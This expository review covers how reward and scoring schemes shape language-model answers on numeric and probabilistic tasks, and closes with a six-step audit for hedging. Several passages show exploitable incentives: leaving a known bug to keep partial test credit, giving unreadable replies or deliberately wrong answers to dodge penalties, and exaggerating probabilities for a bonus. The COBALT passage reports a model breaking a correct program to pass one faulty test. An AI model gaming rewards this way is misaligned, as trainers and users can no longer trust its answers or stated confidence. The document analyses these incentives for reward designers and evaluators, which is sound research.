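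Training on absolute error didn't produce the lowest absolute error either, but the difference is small and may be noise. The paper lists two figures for the effect of switching this model from one training algorithm to another, a 2.4% loss of accuracy within 5 minutes and a 0.2% gain. The loss from the all-or-nothing band is larger and appeared under both algorithms.

Changing the prompt reduced the average error more than changing the reward did. When the prompt included the mean, the quartiles and other statistics for each type of incident, Qwen's mean absolute error fell by 11%, to about 34 minutes, but its accuracy within 5 minutes also fell, to about 39%. A trainer who needs good averages should therefore check what information the model has about long delays, as well as which answers the reward favors.

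### Strict and loose bands in medical calculations

A calculation has one right answer, so the width of the tolerance band affects what the model can learn more than it affects which answer is best. In *MEDCALC-R1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical calculations, such as estimating how well a patient's kidneys clear creatinine. In one experiment, they gave a 3-billion-parameter model all-or-nothing credit with five different tolerances, then tried a hybrid reward.

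| Reward | Accuracy on numerical questions |
|---|---|
| Within 0.001 | 22.5% |
| Within 0.01 | 26.3% |
| Within 0.1 | 24.7% |
| Within 1 | 25.0% |
| Within 10 | 23.3% |
| Hybrid, with a tolerance of 1 | **37.9%** |

The hybrid gives 2 points inside the band and −3 outside it, plus a bonus of at most one point that shrinks exponentially as the error grows. In one of the paper's examples, the correct creatinine clearance is 10.02. An untrained model answered 12.76, which the hybrid would score at −2.94, while the trained model's answer of 10.0 would score 2.98. A tolerance of 10 would accept both answers.

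Wang and colleagues say that a strict band gives the model so little reward that it stays close to where it started, and that a loose one rewards wrong answers and makes training unstable. Their training curves fit this account, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence about which tolerance is best. Even if the test used all 1,048 of the benchmark's questions, each figure would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the accuracies for the five bands differ by less than four points. The 11.6-point gap between the hybrid and the best band is much too large to be sampling error.

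Both parts of the hybrid use fixed amounts of error rather than percentages, which may not suit a test with many different quantities. The smooth part gives e^−1, or 0.37 of a point, for an error of one unit, whether the right answer is 2 or 2,000. When the right answer is large, it gives almost no credit for answers within 5% of it, which often count as correct on the benchmark. Dividing the error by half the width of each question's accepted range would avoid this.

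### Credit for each test passed

Partial credit is also common in training models to write code, where the grader can run a program on many tests. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewards each program with the share of hidden tests it passes. The method trains a model to improve a program over several attempts, judging each attempt only by its immediate reward.

A reward equal to the fraction of tests passed can favour leaving a program partly correct. Suppose the current version passes 14 of 16 tests, which earns 0.875. A rewrite has a 70% chance of passing all 16 and a 30% chance of passing only four. Its expected reward is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.775, so the model earns more on average by leaving the bug in place. If only a fully correct program earned credit, the current version would earn nothing and the rewrite's expected reward would be 0.70.

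Whether that is a bad incentive depends on what the user needs. A program that sorts most lists correctly is of little use, but one that converts 14 out of 16 file formats may be useful. The share of tests passed also depends on how many tests cover the same behaviour. If 12 of 16 tests check easy inputs, a model can earn three quarters of the reward without solving the hard part.

On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, COBALT raised one 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 22.7% to 31.7% and another's from 32.3% to 38.5%. These gains come from the whole method, so they don't show whether the share of tests passed is a better reward than all-or-nothing credit.

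Chen and colleagues also describe a failure that better scoring of the hidden tests wouldn't prevent. A model wrote a correct program, then saw feedback from a test whose expected answer was wrong. It changed the program to pass that test, and the new version failed most of the hidden tests. Adding examples with wrong tests to the training data made the models more resistant to such feedback.

### Rewarding probabilities

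Trainers can also ask for probabilities and use a proper scoring rule as the reward. *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to predict the speed of GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics chip. Testing each kernel on a chip is slow, so developers could use good forecasts to choose which ones to test.

The model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, read a reference kernel and a new one. It then chose one of eight ordered bins for how much faster the new kernel would be, and gave a probability for every bin. The researchers compared three rewards. The first awarded one point for choosing the right bin. The second added one minus the Brier score of the probabilities, with the Brier score halved so that it runs from 0 to 1. The third added one minus the RPS, which the paper calls the CRPS.

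Adding a point for the right bin preserves the incentive to be honest. A model maximizes its expected score by choosing the bin it thinks most likely and reporting probabilities that match its belief, and an honest model does both. This is true even if the grader takes the chosen bin from the probabilities, because honest probabilities are highest for the most likely bin.

The argument fails if the model states only its confidence in its own answer. Suppose the reward is one point for a right answer minus three times the squared error of the stated confidence. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.60 − 3 × 0.24 = −0.12. The model could get 0 instead by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. With a weight of one on the squared error, the honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36, and answers with a better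 chance of being right always have a higher expected reward. The eight-bin forecast avoids this problem at any weight, because the grader compares it with the true speed and the model can't choose something easier to predict.

The main measure was recovered speedup, which compares the fastest kernel in a selected group with the fastest overall. The researchers ranked 480 kernels by expected speedup and selected the top 1% to 50%. The untrained model recovered 82.9% on average. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, and forecast error is the distance between the chosen bin's speedup and the actual speedup.

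| Reward | Change in recovered speedup (points) | Change in calibration error | Change in forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin only | −1.29 | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Right bin and RPS | −1.05 | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Right bin and Brier score | +2.06 | −0.106 | +0.130 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that the Brier reward makes the model better at ranking kernels, and find it surprising that the RPS, which accounts for the order of the bins, does not. The changes in recovered speedup are too small to support either point. When the researchers sampled the untrained model's forecasts three times, its recovered speedup had a standard deviation of 3.85 points, so the average of three samples has a standard error of about 2.7 points. All three changes are smaller than that. The repeated samples also don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

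The evidence on calibration is stronger. The Brier reward cut the calibration error from 0.441 to 0.335. Random variation from sampling the forecasts can't explain a drop that large, because the untrained model's results varied by only about 0.011 between repeats. The trained model was still badly overconfident or underconfident on many kernels.

The RPS may also have had too little weight to matter. If a model is certain of the bin next to the right one, it loses a full point under this version of the Brier score but only one seventh of a point under the RPS. That is a small incentive compared with the whole point for the right bin, which would explain why the first two rows of the table are so alike. A fairer comparison would put the two scores on a similar scale before adding them to the reward.

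Forecast error rose under all three rewards. This is less surprising because the point for the right bin rewards predicting the most likely bin, while absolute error is lowest at the median. The ranking of kernels uses a third summary, the mean.

The researchers then used the Brier-trained model's forecasts in a real search for faster kernels. With the same number of measurements, the search with forecasts found a faster kernel than the search without them on three of six tasks, did about as well on one and worse on two. They did not run the search with the untrained model's forecasts, so we can't tell whether the reward made a difference.

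### Does it matter which proper rule?

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate version of GPT-OSS-120B with each of five strictly proper scoring rules. They used 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events for training and tested each version on 965 others. Two of the rules come from a family that lets the designer choose which probabilities matter most. Beta(2,8) puts the most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on those near 50%.

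| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | **0.513** | **0.043** |
| Brier | **0.1648** | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 |

Lower is better in every column. All five rewards have the same best answer, so any differences must come from how the model learns. If two rollouts give probabilities of 1% and 5% and the event happens, their log scores differ by 1.61 and their Brier scores by 0.08. If the probabilities are 40% and 60%, the differences are 0.41 and 0.20. The log score therefore gives a much stronger training signal than the Brier score on small probabilities that turn out to be wrong.

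Beta(8,8) did worst, probably because it gives nearly the same score to a forecast of 5% and one of 15%. Only 28.5% of the events in the test happened, so many good forecasts were low.

The choice between the log and Brier rewards seems to matter little for overall accuracy. In the main comparison, the model trained on the Brier score had a slightly better Brier score. When Turtel and colleagues trained each version three times, the order reversed, with average Brier scores of 0.1651 for the log reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward. That gap is smaller than the differences among the three Brier-trained models, which were as large as 0.0047. The log reward still had the lower average calibration error, at 0.043 compared with 0.066.

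### Rewarding a group of guesses

A model that gives single numbers can still learn to express uncertainty through the spread of its repeated answers to a question. Ordinary rewards discourage this spread. Under squared error, giving the mean earns the highest expected reward, so a fully trained model would give the same number every time.

*Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Distribution-Aware Reward, which treats the rollouts as a sample from a forecast and uses the CRPS to score them together. Each rollout's reward is the amount by which including it improves the group's score. Giving every rollout the group's score would teach the model nothing, because none would beat the average.

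In their example, the correct answer is 5 and three rollouts produce the guesses 3, 4 and 8. The average distance from the correct answer is 2. Half the average distance between two guesses drawn from the group, counting each guess's zero distance from itself, is 1.11. The group's loss is therefore 2 − 1.11 = 0.89. Without the 8, the loss would be 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, so the reward for the 8 is the reduction in loss, 0.36.

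| Guess | Squared-error reward | Distribution-Aware Reward | Same method with the "fair" CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 0.11 | −0.33 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| 8 | −9 | 0.36 | 0.67 |

Judged alone, the 8 is the worst guess, but it gets the same reward as the 4 because it is the only guess above the truth. The 3 gets less because the 4 is also below the truth and is closer to it. The last column uses the version of the CRPS that leaves out each guess's distance from itself, which increases the 8's reward relative to the others.

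That difference matters because, as Park and colleagues show, the ordinary formula with *K* rollouts shrinks the term for spread by a factor of λ = (*K* − 1)/*K* on average. We can work out what this does to the best-scoring distribution. At any cut point, let *G* be the probability that the truth lies below it and *F* the share of the model's guesses that do. The expected loss at that cut is

*F*(1 − *G*) + *G*(1 − *F*) − λ*F*(1 − *F*),

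which is lowest when *F* = ½ + (*G* − ½)/λ, or at 0 or 1 if this formula goes outside that range. If λ were 1, the best *F* would equal *G*, and the model should spread its guesses exactly as it believes. With the 12 rollouts that Park and colleagues used, *F* reaches zero when *G* is still 1/24. The model therefore does best by never guessing in the lowest 4% or the highest 4% of its belief. For a belief shaped like a normal curve, this makes the spread of the guesses about a fifth too narrow. With four rollouts, the model should leave out an eighth at each end.

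The fair version, which removes this bias, isn't among the alternatives that Park and colleagues tested.

Their method did well on accuracy. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the right numbers from examples, and with a squared-error reward. The first two rows below show rank correlation, where higher is better, and the other three show typical error, where lower is better.

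| Task | Fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | Distribution-Aware Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time of GPU kernels | 0.61 | 0.60 | **0.66** |
| Memory use of Python programs | 0.93 | 0.92 | **0.96** |
| Solubility of molecules | 0.881 | 0.878 | **0.871** |
| Energy of dissolving in water | 2.755 | 2.561 | **2.360** |
| Tendency to dissolve in fat | 0.820 | 0.822 | **0.776** |

These figures use the average of 32 answers per question, which helps to explain why spread can improve accuracy, since errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel. For the kernels, the training rollouts fell on both sides of the truth on 53.6% of questions with the Distribution-Aware Reward and 37.7% with squared error.

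The results on uncertainty are more mixed. The new reward had the best CRPS on four of the five tasks, but on the kernels it did worse than fine-tuning (0.339 against 0.307), and its guesses had about a third of the spread. The shortage of credit for spread would narrow the guesses by only about a fifth, so something else must have narrowed them too. Park and colleagues note that the new reward comes out slightly ahead if they leave out the worst 2% of cases, but those are the cases where an overconfident forecast does the most damage, so leaving them out removes much of what the score is meant to measure.

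They also report that, after they rescaled each method's spread to fit the data better, the new reward's 90% ranges missed their intended coverage by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for fine-tuning and 42 for squared error. Because of the rescaling, these figures show that the new reward's guesses spread out more on harder questions, but they don't show that the raw spread was the right size.

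### How the training method can undo a proper reward

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division can change which answer is best. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half of the rollouts give a forecast of 70% while the other half give 90%. The grader uses the Brier score.

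| Outcome | Advantage of saying 90%, average subtracted | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens (70%) | +0.04 | +1 |
| It doesn't happen (30%) | −0.16 | −1 |
| Expected | −0.02 | +0.40 |

The Brier score rewards honesty because being wrong at 90% loses four times as much as being right gains. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size, so the update favours 90% and, by the same reasoning, would go on to favour 99%. For closely spaced rollouts, any smooth proper rule for a yes-or-no question in effect rewards only being on the right side of 50%.

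The same step can turn a reward for reporting the mean into a reward for reporting the median. Suppose delays last 13 minutes 70% of the time and 100 minutes 30% of the time, so the median is 13 and the mean is about 39. Half the rollouts guess 19 and half guess 21. Squared error favours 21 on average, because that guess gains far more when the delay is long than it loses when the delay is short. After the division, the size of the gain or loss no longer matters, so training favours 19, which is closer to the actual delay 70% of the time. The squared-error models in Park and colleagues' comparison were trained this way, so they may not have learned to report means.

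Turtel and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the average without dividing. Park and colleagues see an advantage in dividing, because it lets them use the same settings for quantities on very different scales. A trainer can get that benefit safely by dividing all the rewards for a task by a fixed number chosen in advance. Turtel and colleagues also omit the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because it makes the best answer a compromise between the honest answer and the original model's answer.

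Some methods skip questions on which the rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. DAPO, which produced the best transit results, keeps only groups with some guesses inside the tolerance and some outside. An incident that lasts much longer than every guess then has no effect on the model, even though such incidents would teach it about long delays. Skipping them could undermine a reward based on absolute error. But Fang and colleagues' absolute-error reward did no better with GRPO, which doesn't skip these groups, so skipping alone can't explain the disappointing result.

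Trainers also have to decide how to score a reply when the grader can't find an answer in it. In the transit study, the absolute-error reward scores such a reply as if its error equaled the tolerance. If the tolerance is 30 minutes, a model that expects to be off by 60 minutes would get a higher reward by giving no readable number. There is no sign that the models learned to do this, since the share of readable answers rose to 100% in most runs.

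It is safer to score an unreadable reply no higher than the worst possible valid answer. Khan and colleagues give it zero, which is also the lowest score a valid forecast can receive. Turtel and colleagues limit probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the lowest log reward for a valid forecast is about −6.9. They give unreadable replies −8.

A very large penalty for one reply shrinks the differences among the other rewards if the trainer also divides by the standard deviation. Suppose seven rollouts have rewards close to −0.5 and one unreadable reply gets −8. The standard deviation of the group is then about 2.5, so a difference of 0.1 between two good forecasts shrinks to 0.04. The model learns from that group to write readable replies, but it learns little about forecasting.

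A format bonus is harmless if every readable forecast gets the same amount, but it can distort the answer if it depends on the forecast's content. For example, a trainer who wants clear answers might add 0.05 whenever the model gives one outcome a probability of at least 70%. If the model's estimate for an event is 55%, reporting 70% worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.15², or 0.0225, so exaggerating to collect the bonus increases its expected reward.

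MedCalc-R1 adds one reward for following the required layout and another for writing down a valid medical formula, as judged by a second language model. The formula reward seems to help, since removing it lowered accuracy on the full test from 51.3% to 46.9%, and removing the hybrid reward as well lowered it to 39.6%. But a judge with 14 billion parameters gave better results than one with 32 billion, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the larger model rejecting too many formulas.

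## Checking whether a scheme rewards hedging

Designers can check a scheme for hedging in six steps, starting with the marking rule alone and ending with new runs of the model. All six steps use the same example, with invented numbers. A benchmark has 100 questions about rents in different cities. For each question, the model must pick the most likely of five categories, from 1 (large fall) to 5 (large rise). The grader takes off a quarter of the mark for each step between the model's answer and the correct category, but the prompt doesn't include this rule. Rents fell sharply in 20 cities, fell slightly in 20, stayed the same in 15, rose slightly in 15 and rose sharply in 30. Two models, A and B, have already answered every question.

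### Step 1: Write out the payoffs

To check a scheme, an evaluator can list the mark for every combination of answer and truth, including awkward replies such as "I don't know" or two categories at once. The evaluator can then work out the best-scoring answer for a few beliefs that respondents might hold. For all three beliefs below, "large rise" is the most likely category and therefore the honest answer.

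| Belief (probabilities of 1 to 5) | Best answer, absolute distance | Marks lost by answering 5 | Best answer, squared distance | Marks lost by answering 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.03, 0.10, 0.25, 0.60 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0.015 |
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.45 | 4 | 0.025 | 4 | 0.069 |
| 0.35, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.40 | 3 | 0.075 | 3 | 0.238 |

Under the benchmark's scheme, a fairly confident respondent gains nothing by moving away from the answer they think most likely, but an unsure one can expect a higher score by answering nearer the middle. The beliefs used in the check should include lopsided and two-peaked ones, because even a scheme that strongly rewards hedging looks harmless when a belief is symmetric around a single peak.

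This step shows what the scheme rewards, but not whether any model has learned to exploit it.

### Step 2: Score respondents who know nothing

The next table adds four respondents who never read the questions. It includes the two models for comparison.

| Respondent (invented data) | Exact match | Absolute distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sheet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "No change" every time | 0.150 | 0.663 | 0.853 |
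| "Large rise" every time | 0.300 | 0.538 | 0.641 |
| Random guesses at the base rates | 0.215 | 0.571 | 0.709 |
| Model A | 0.300 | 0.753 | 0.896 |
| Model B | 0.460 | 0.735 | 0.829 |

Always answering "no change" scores 0.663, so model A's 0.753 represents only 27% of the marks available above that baseline. Under squared distance, model B scores worse than the same constant answer, although its exact-match score shows that it can answer many of the questions correctly.

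The best constant depends on the scheme, so the auditor should try every constant. For example, a constant guess beat every trained model at the widest tolerance in the transit study. Including a respondent who knows very little also helps, like the two-answer rater who got a perfect within-one score. The auditor should choose the constants using older questions, so that the choice isn't based on hindsight.

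If a test deducts marks for wrong answers, a model can score higher by answering nothing. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer on HLE, a very hard question set. At penalties of 10 or more, all ten had negative average scores, while declining every question would have scored zero. The researchers then replaced each model's decisions about whether to answer with the best ones given its stated confidence. All ten scores improved, which the researchers take as a sign that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. But all ten scores were still negative, so some of the gain may come from answering fewer questions.

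### Check the grader too

The empty sheet also tests the grader, which should give it zero. A sheet of official answers should get full marks. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, ran both checks on six language-model judges, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Each judge graded every sheet three times. The empty sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings. The official answers, available for 16 of the questions, averaged 0.990 of full marks. Three of their 288 gradings were below 0.9, and each was a zero from a judge that gave the same answer full marks the other two times.

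The judges relied heavily on the official answer. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the detailed marking criteria and found no measurable loss of reliability. When he removed the official answer as well, a measure of agreement between judges fell from 0.888 to 0.628, on a scale where 1 would mean the judges were interchangeable. Scores also rose by 7.4% of full marks.

Passing at both ends of the scale is weak evidence about the middle, where partial credit lies. The most and least generous judges' marks for the same answer differed by an average of 2% of full marks on questions with only two possible marks, and by about 9% on questions with intermediate marks. The questions differ in other ways too, but the larger gap is a reason to test partial marks separately. The judges also gave all six models' essays nearly the same marks. Without human markers, Lin couldn't tell whether the essays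 were equally good or the judges couldn't distinguish them.

An auditor can add sheets that deserve a known partial mark, such as official answers with half the required points deleted. The auditor can also add a sheet of vague answers that fit any outcome. If a language model applies the rents scheme, the auditor can give it all 25 combinations of answer and truth and compare its marks with the payoffs from step 1.

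Simple programs make mistakes too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer for multiple-choice questions that treated the last option mentioned in a reply as the answer. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer took the answer from the explanation. On one test, this gave the model with terser replies a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the scorer read the answer from the line that the prompt had asked for.

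Graders can also disagree about what counts as declining to answer. Moon had people and a second model label replies without being told which model wrote them or how the grader had marked them. On a random sample of 240 replies, the language-model grader matched the agreed labels 97% of the time, and a program that looked for set phrases matched 84%. For three of the four model families, nearly every abstention lacked an explicit statement in its first sentence, so the program missed almost all of them.

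### Step 3: Rescore the saved answers

In the invented example, B leads A by 16 points under exact match, while A leads under both distance schemes. A's lead of 0.018 under absolute distance is well within sampling error for 100 questions, so only B's lead under exact match and A's lead under the other distance scheme suggest a real difference.

A change in ranking means the choice of scheme matters, but, as with the rescored actuarial questions, it doesn't show that either model was hedging. B may also be the better model for this question, which asked for the most likely category.

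It is worth saving the full replies and, where possible, the probabilities of all the options. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) did this for a questionnaire with eight items, each scored from 0 to 3, and compared taking the most likely score for each item with taking the probability-weighted average. The two rules can give very different totals. If a model gives a score of 0 a probability of 40% and each other score 20% on every item, the total is 0 under the first rule and 9.6 out of 24 under the second.

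### Step 4: Break the errors down by true category

The table shows what model A answered for each true category.

| Truth (invented data) | Answered 1 | Answered 2 | Answered 3 | Answered 4 | Answered 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 large fall | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 small fall | 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 no change | 0 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 small rise | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| 5 large rise | 0 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 3 |

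Model A chose the two end categories only 7 times, although they were correct 50 times. GPT-5 also avoided the end grades on the clock drawings. But Model A may be unable to tell large rises from small ones, since it answered 4 or 5 for 60% of the large rises and 53% of the small ones.

The auditor should also read the table down the columns, just as a forecast's slope needs checking in both directions. When A answered 2, 3 or 4, the true categories averaged 2.2, 3.1 and 4.1 respectively, as they would for a good forecaster who reported means. But the question asked for the most likely category, and when A answered "small rise", the most common outcome was a large rise (15 of 29).

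### Step 5: Compare point answers with a stated distribution

The next step is to ask the same model for a probability for every category, in a new conversation so that it can't see its earlier answer. Only questions on which the mean, median and most likely category differ are useful. Suppose they differ on 30 of the 100 questions, and A's point answer matches the mean on 17, the median on 6, the most likely category on 4 and none of them on 3. A is then mostly reporting means, although the question asked for something else.

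The auditor should also check A's distributions. Stating the base rates on every question would give an average ranked probability score of 0.214, where lower is better. If A's distributions score 0.18, they contain some information beyond the base rates. Outcomes to which A assigns a 40% probability should also happen about 40% of the time. If large moves happen much more often than A's probabilities imply, those probabilities have the same bias towards the middle as its point answers.

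The economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams made this comparison with human forecasters in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (2009), using an American survey in which forecasters give both kinds of answer about economic growth and inflation. Most point predictions were close to the centre of the forecaster's own distribution. Those that differed tended to be more favourable about the economy than the distribution was. Their earlier working paper (2006) reports that forecasters who gave favourable point predictions in one survey tended to do so again in later ones. They recommend that surveys collect probabilities instead of point predictions.

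If forecasters don't state their distributions, an auditor can test whether their errors look like those of someone reporting means, medians or modes. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* did this for people's predictions of their own income, and rejected the mean and the median but not the mode. The test can't identify the score a forecaster had in mind, because different penalties can have the same best answer. *Interpretation of point forecasts with unkown directive* (2015) likewise argues that forecasts and outcomes alone don't reveal the forecaster's loss function.

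A model's stated probabilities may also leave out some of the information the model has. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The decision often helped to predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for the stated probability, which means that the probability had left out relevant information. The discrepancies were small for the strongest models. A mismatch between a point answer and a stated distribution is therefore evidence, but not proof, of shading.

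### Step 6: Run the items with and without the rule

Finally, an auditor can run the same questions with and without the scoring rule in the prompt, repeating each version several times to measure ordinary variation and including rules with different best answers. Model A used an end category 7 times in the saved run. Suppose it does so 5 to 9 times when the auditor repeats the original prompt, 8 times when the prompt says only exact matches earn credit, and 6 times when it describes the squared-distance scheme. If A's stated distributions make an end category the most likely on 41 questions, following the exact-match rule would have produced about 41 end answers, so the rule doesn't seem to affect A's answers.

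Nothing else in the prompt should change. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), the baseline prompt for maths questions already lets the model say "I don't know", so adding the penalties doesn't introduce that option. But the version with penalties also tells the model to maximise its expected reward, which could have its own effect. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) adds a scoring paragraph to engineering problems and notes that this paragraph also draws attention to the option of declining.

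Small changes in wording can matter more than the rule. With a stated threshold of 0.75, Moon's models abstained 35% of the time under one paraphrase and 10% under another, so an auditor should test several paraphrases. It also helps to check individual questions for inconsistency, because a model with a fixed belief should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. Moon found such inconsistencies on 1% to 40% of questions, depending on the model version.

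### Do models respond to stated incentives?

Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, gave GPT-OSS-20B the same arithmetic and calendar problems with two kinds of prompt, one praising caution and the other praising confident, concise answers. They ran each prompt 24 times at medium and high reasoning effort. The table converts their percentages to counts.

| Reasoning effort | Prompt praises | Right answers | Replies with hedging words |
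|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Caution | 15 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Medium | Confidence | 15 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| High | Caution | 19 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| High | Confidence | 16 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The paper also reports four confident errors with the cautious prompt and eight with the other, and concludes that the wording changes the mix of errors more than it changes the model's ability. These counts seem to come from the high-effort runs. If so, the drop of four confident errors corresponds to three more right answers and only one more hedge or refusal.

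With so few runs, chance could easily produce these differences. The study had no neutral prompt, so we can't tell whether praise for caution increased hedging or praise for confidence reduced it. The cautious prompt also invited the model to hedge when unsure, so the model may have been following an instruction rather than responding to a reward. The study tested only one model and no numerical scoring rule.

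Yamin and colleagues did tell four models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error, then measured how far the answers moved from those given without that statement. They used 200 cases from each of four medical tasks, with five repeats. Another version of the paper includes a prompt that names absolute error instead. The figures are averages over the four tasks, on a 0-to-1 probability scale.

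| Model | Ordinary variation between repeats | Difference when told squared error | Difference when told absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.096 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.217 |

The researchers consider the differences for the first three models comparable to ordinary variation. That doesn't show whether the models understood the squared-error rule. Squared error rewards honest probabilities, so an honest model that understood the rule would give the same answers as before, as would a model that ignored it.

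Absolute error gives a better test. On a yes-or-no question, it is equivalent to scoring the probability placed on the correct answer, so the best-scoring answer is 0% or 100%. If a model's original probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving to those extremes would change them by about 0.29 on the paper's measure. The first three models' probabilities moved by about a third of that or less. Llama's moved further, but by the same amount under both rules, so it was probably reacting to the extra paragraph rather than to the incentive.

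The comparison with ordinary variation could miss a small effect. According to one description of the method, the differences are between averages of five repeats. If so, chance alone would produce differences only about 0.63 times as large as the ordinary variation, and the differences for all four models are larger than that. The measure also ignores direction, so it can't show whether probabilities moved towards the middle or the ends.

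The evidence on declining to answer is similar. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raising the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 hardly changed how often models abstained or how confident they said they were. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Moon gave models the probability that their own answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. The 12 main model versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Qwen3-14B, a larger model, scored 0.46, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstentions on its own answers by only 3.4 percentage points.

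None of these experiments tests whether a stated rule changes which category a model chooses on an ordered scale. Designers who want to know that will have to run step 6 on their own questions.

### Three explanations of a cautious answer

A model may choose a middle category because it is responding to the score, because it is uncertain, or because earlier training taught it to avoid extremes. Steps 5 and 6 together can distinguish these causes.

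| Explanation | Point answer compared with the stated distribution | Effect of changing the stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real uncertainty | Matches the summary that the question asked for | None |
| Response to the stated score | Matches the summary that the score rewards | Moves to the new best-scoring answer |
| Habit | Stays near the middle even when the requested summary is at an end | None |

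In the invented example, uncertainty can explain why A's distributions are wide, but not why A so rarely gives the category it considers most likely. Changing the stated rule has no clear effect, so a habit is the best explanation. A model can also be uncertain and have a habit. Its point answers will then be closer to the middle than its distributions justify.

A model may have learned to hedge from training on distance-based rewards, and may keep hedging whatever the prompt says about marking. To test this, developers can compare versions of the model saved before and after that training, or train two copies that differ only in the reward. Outsiders usually have access only to the finished model, so they can detect the hedging but not its source.
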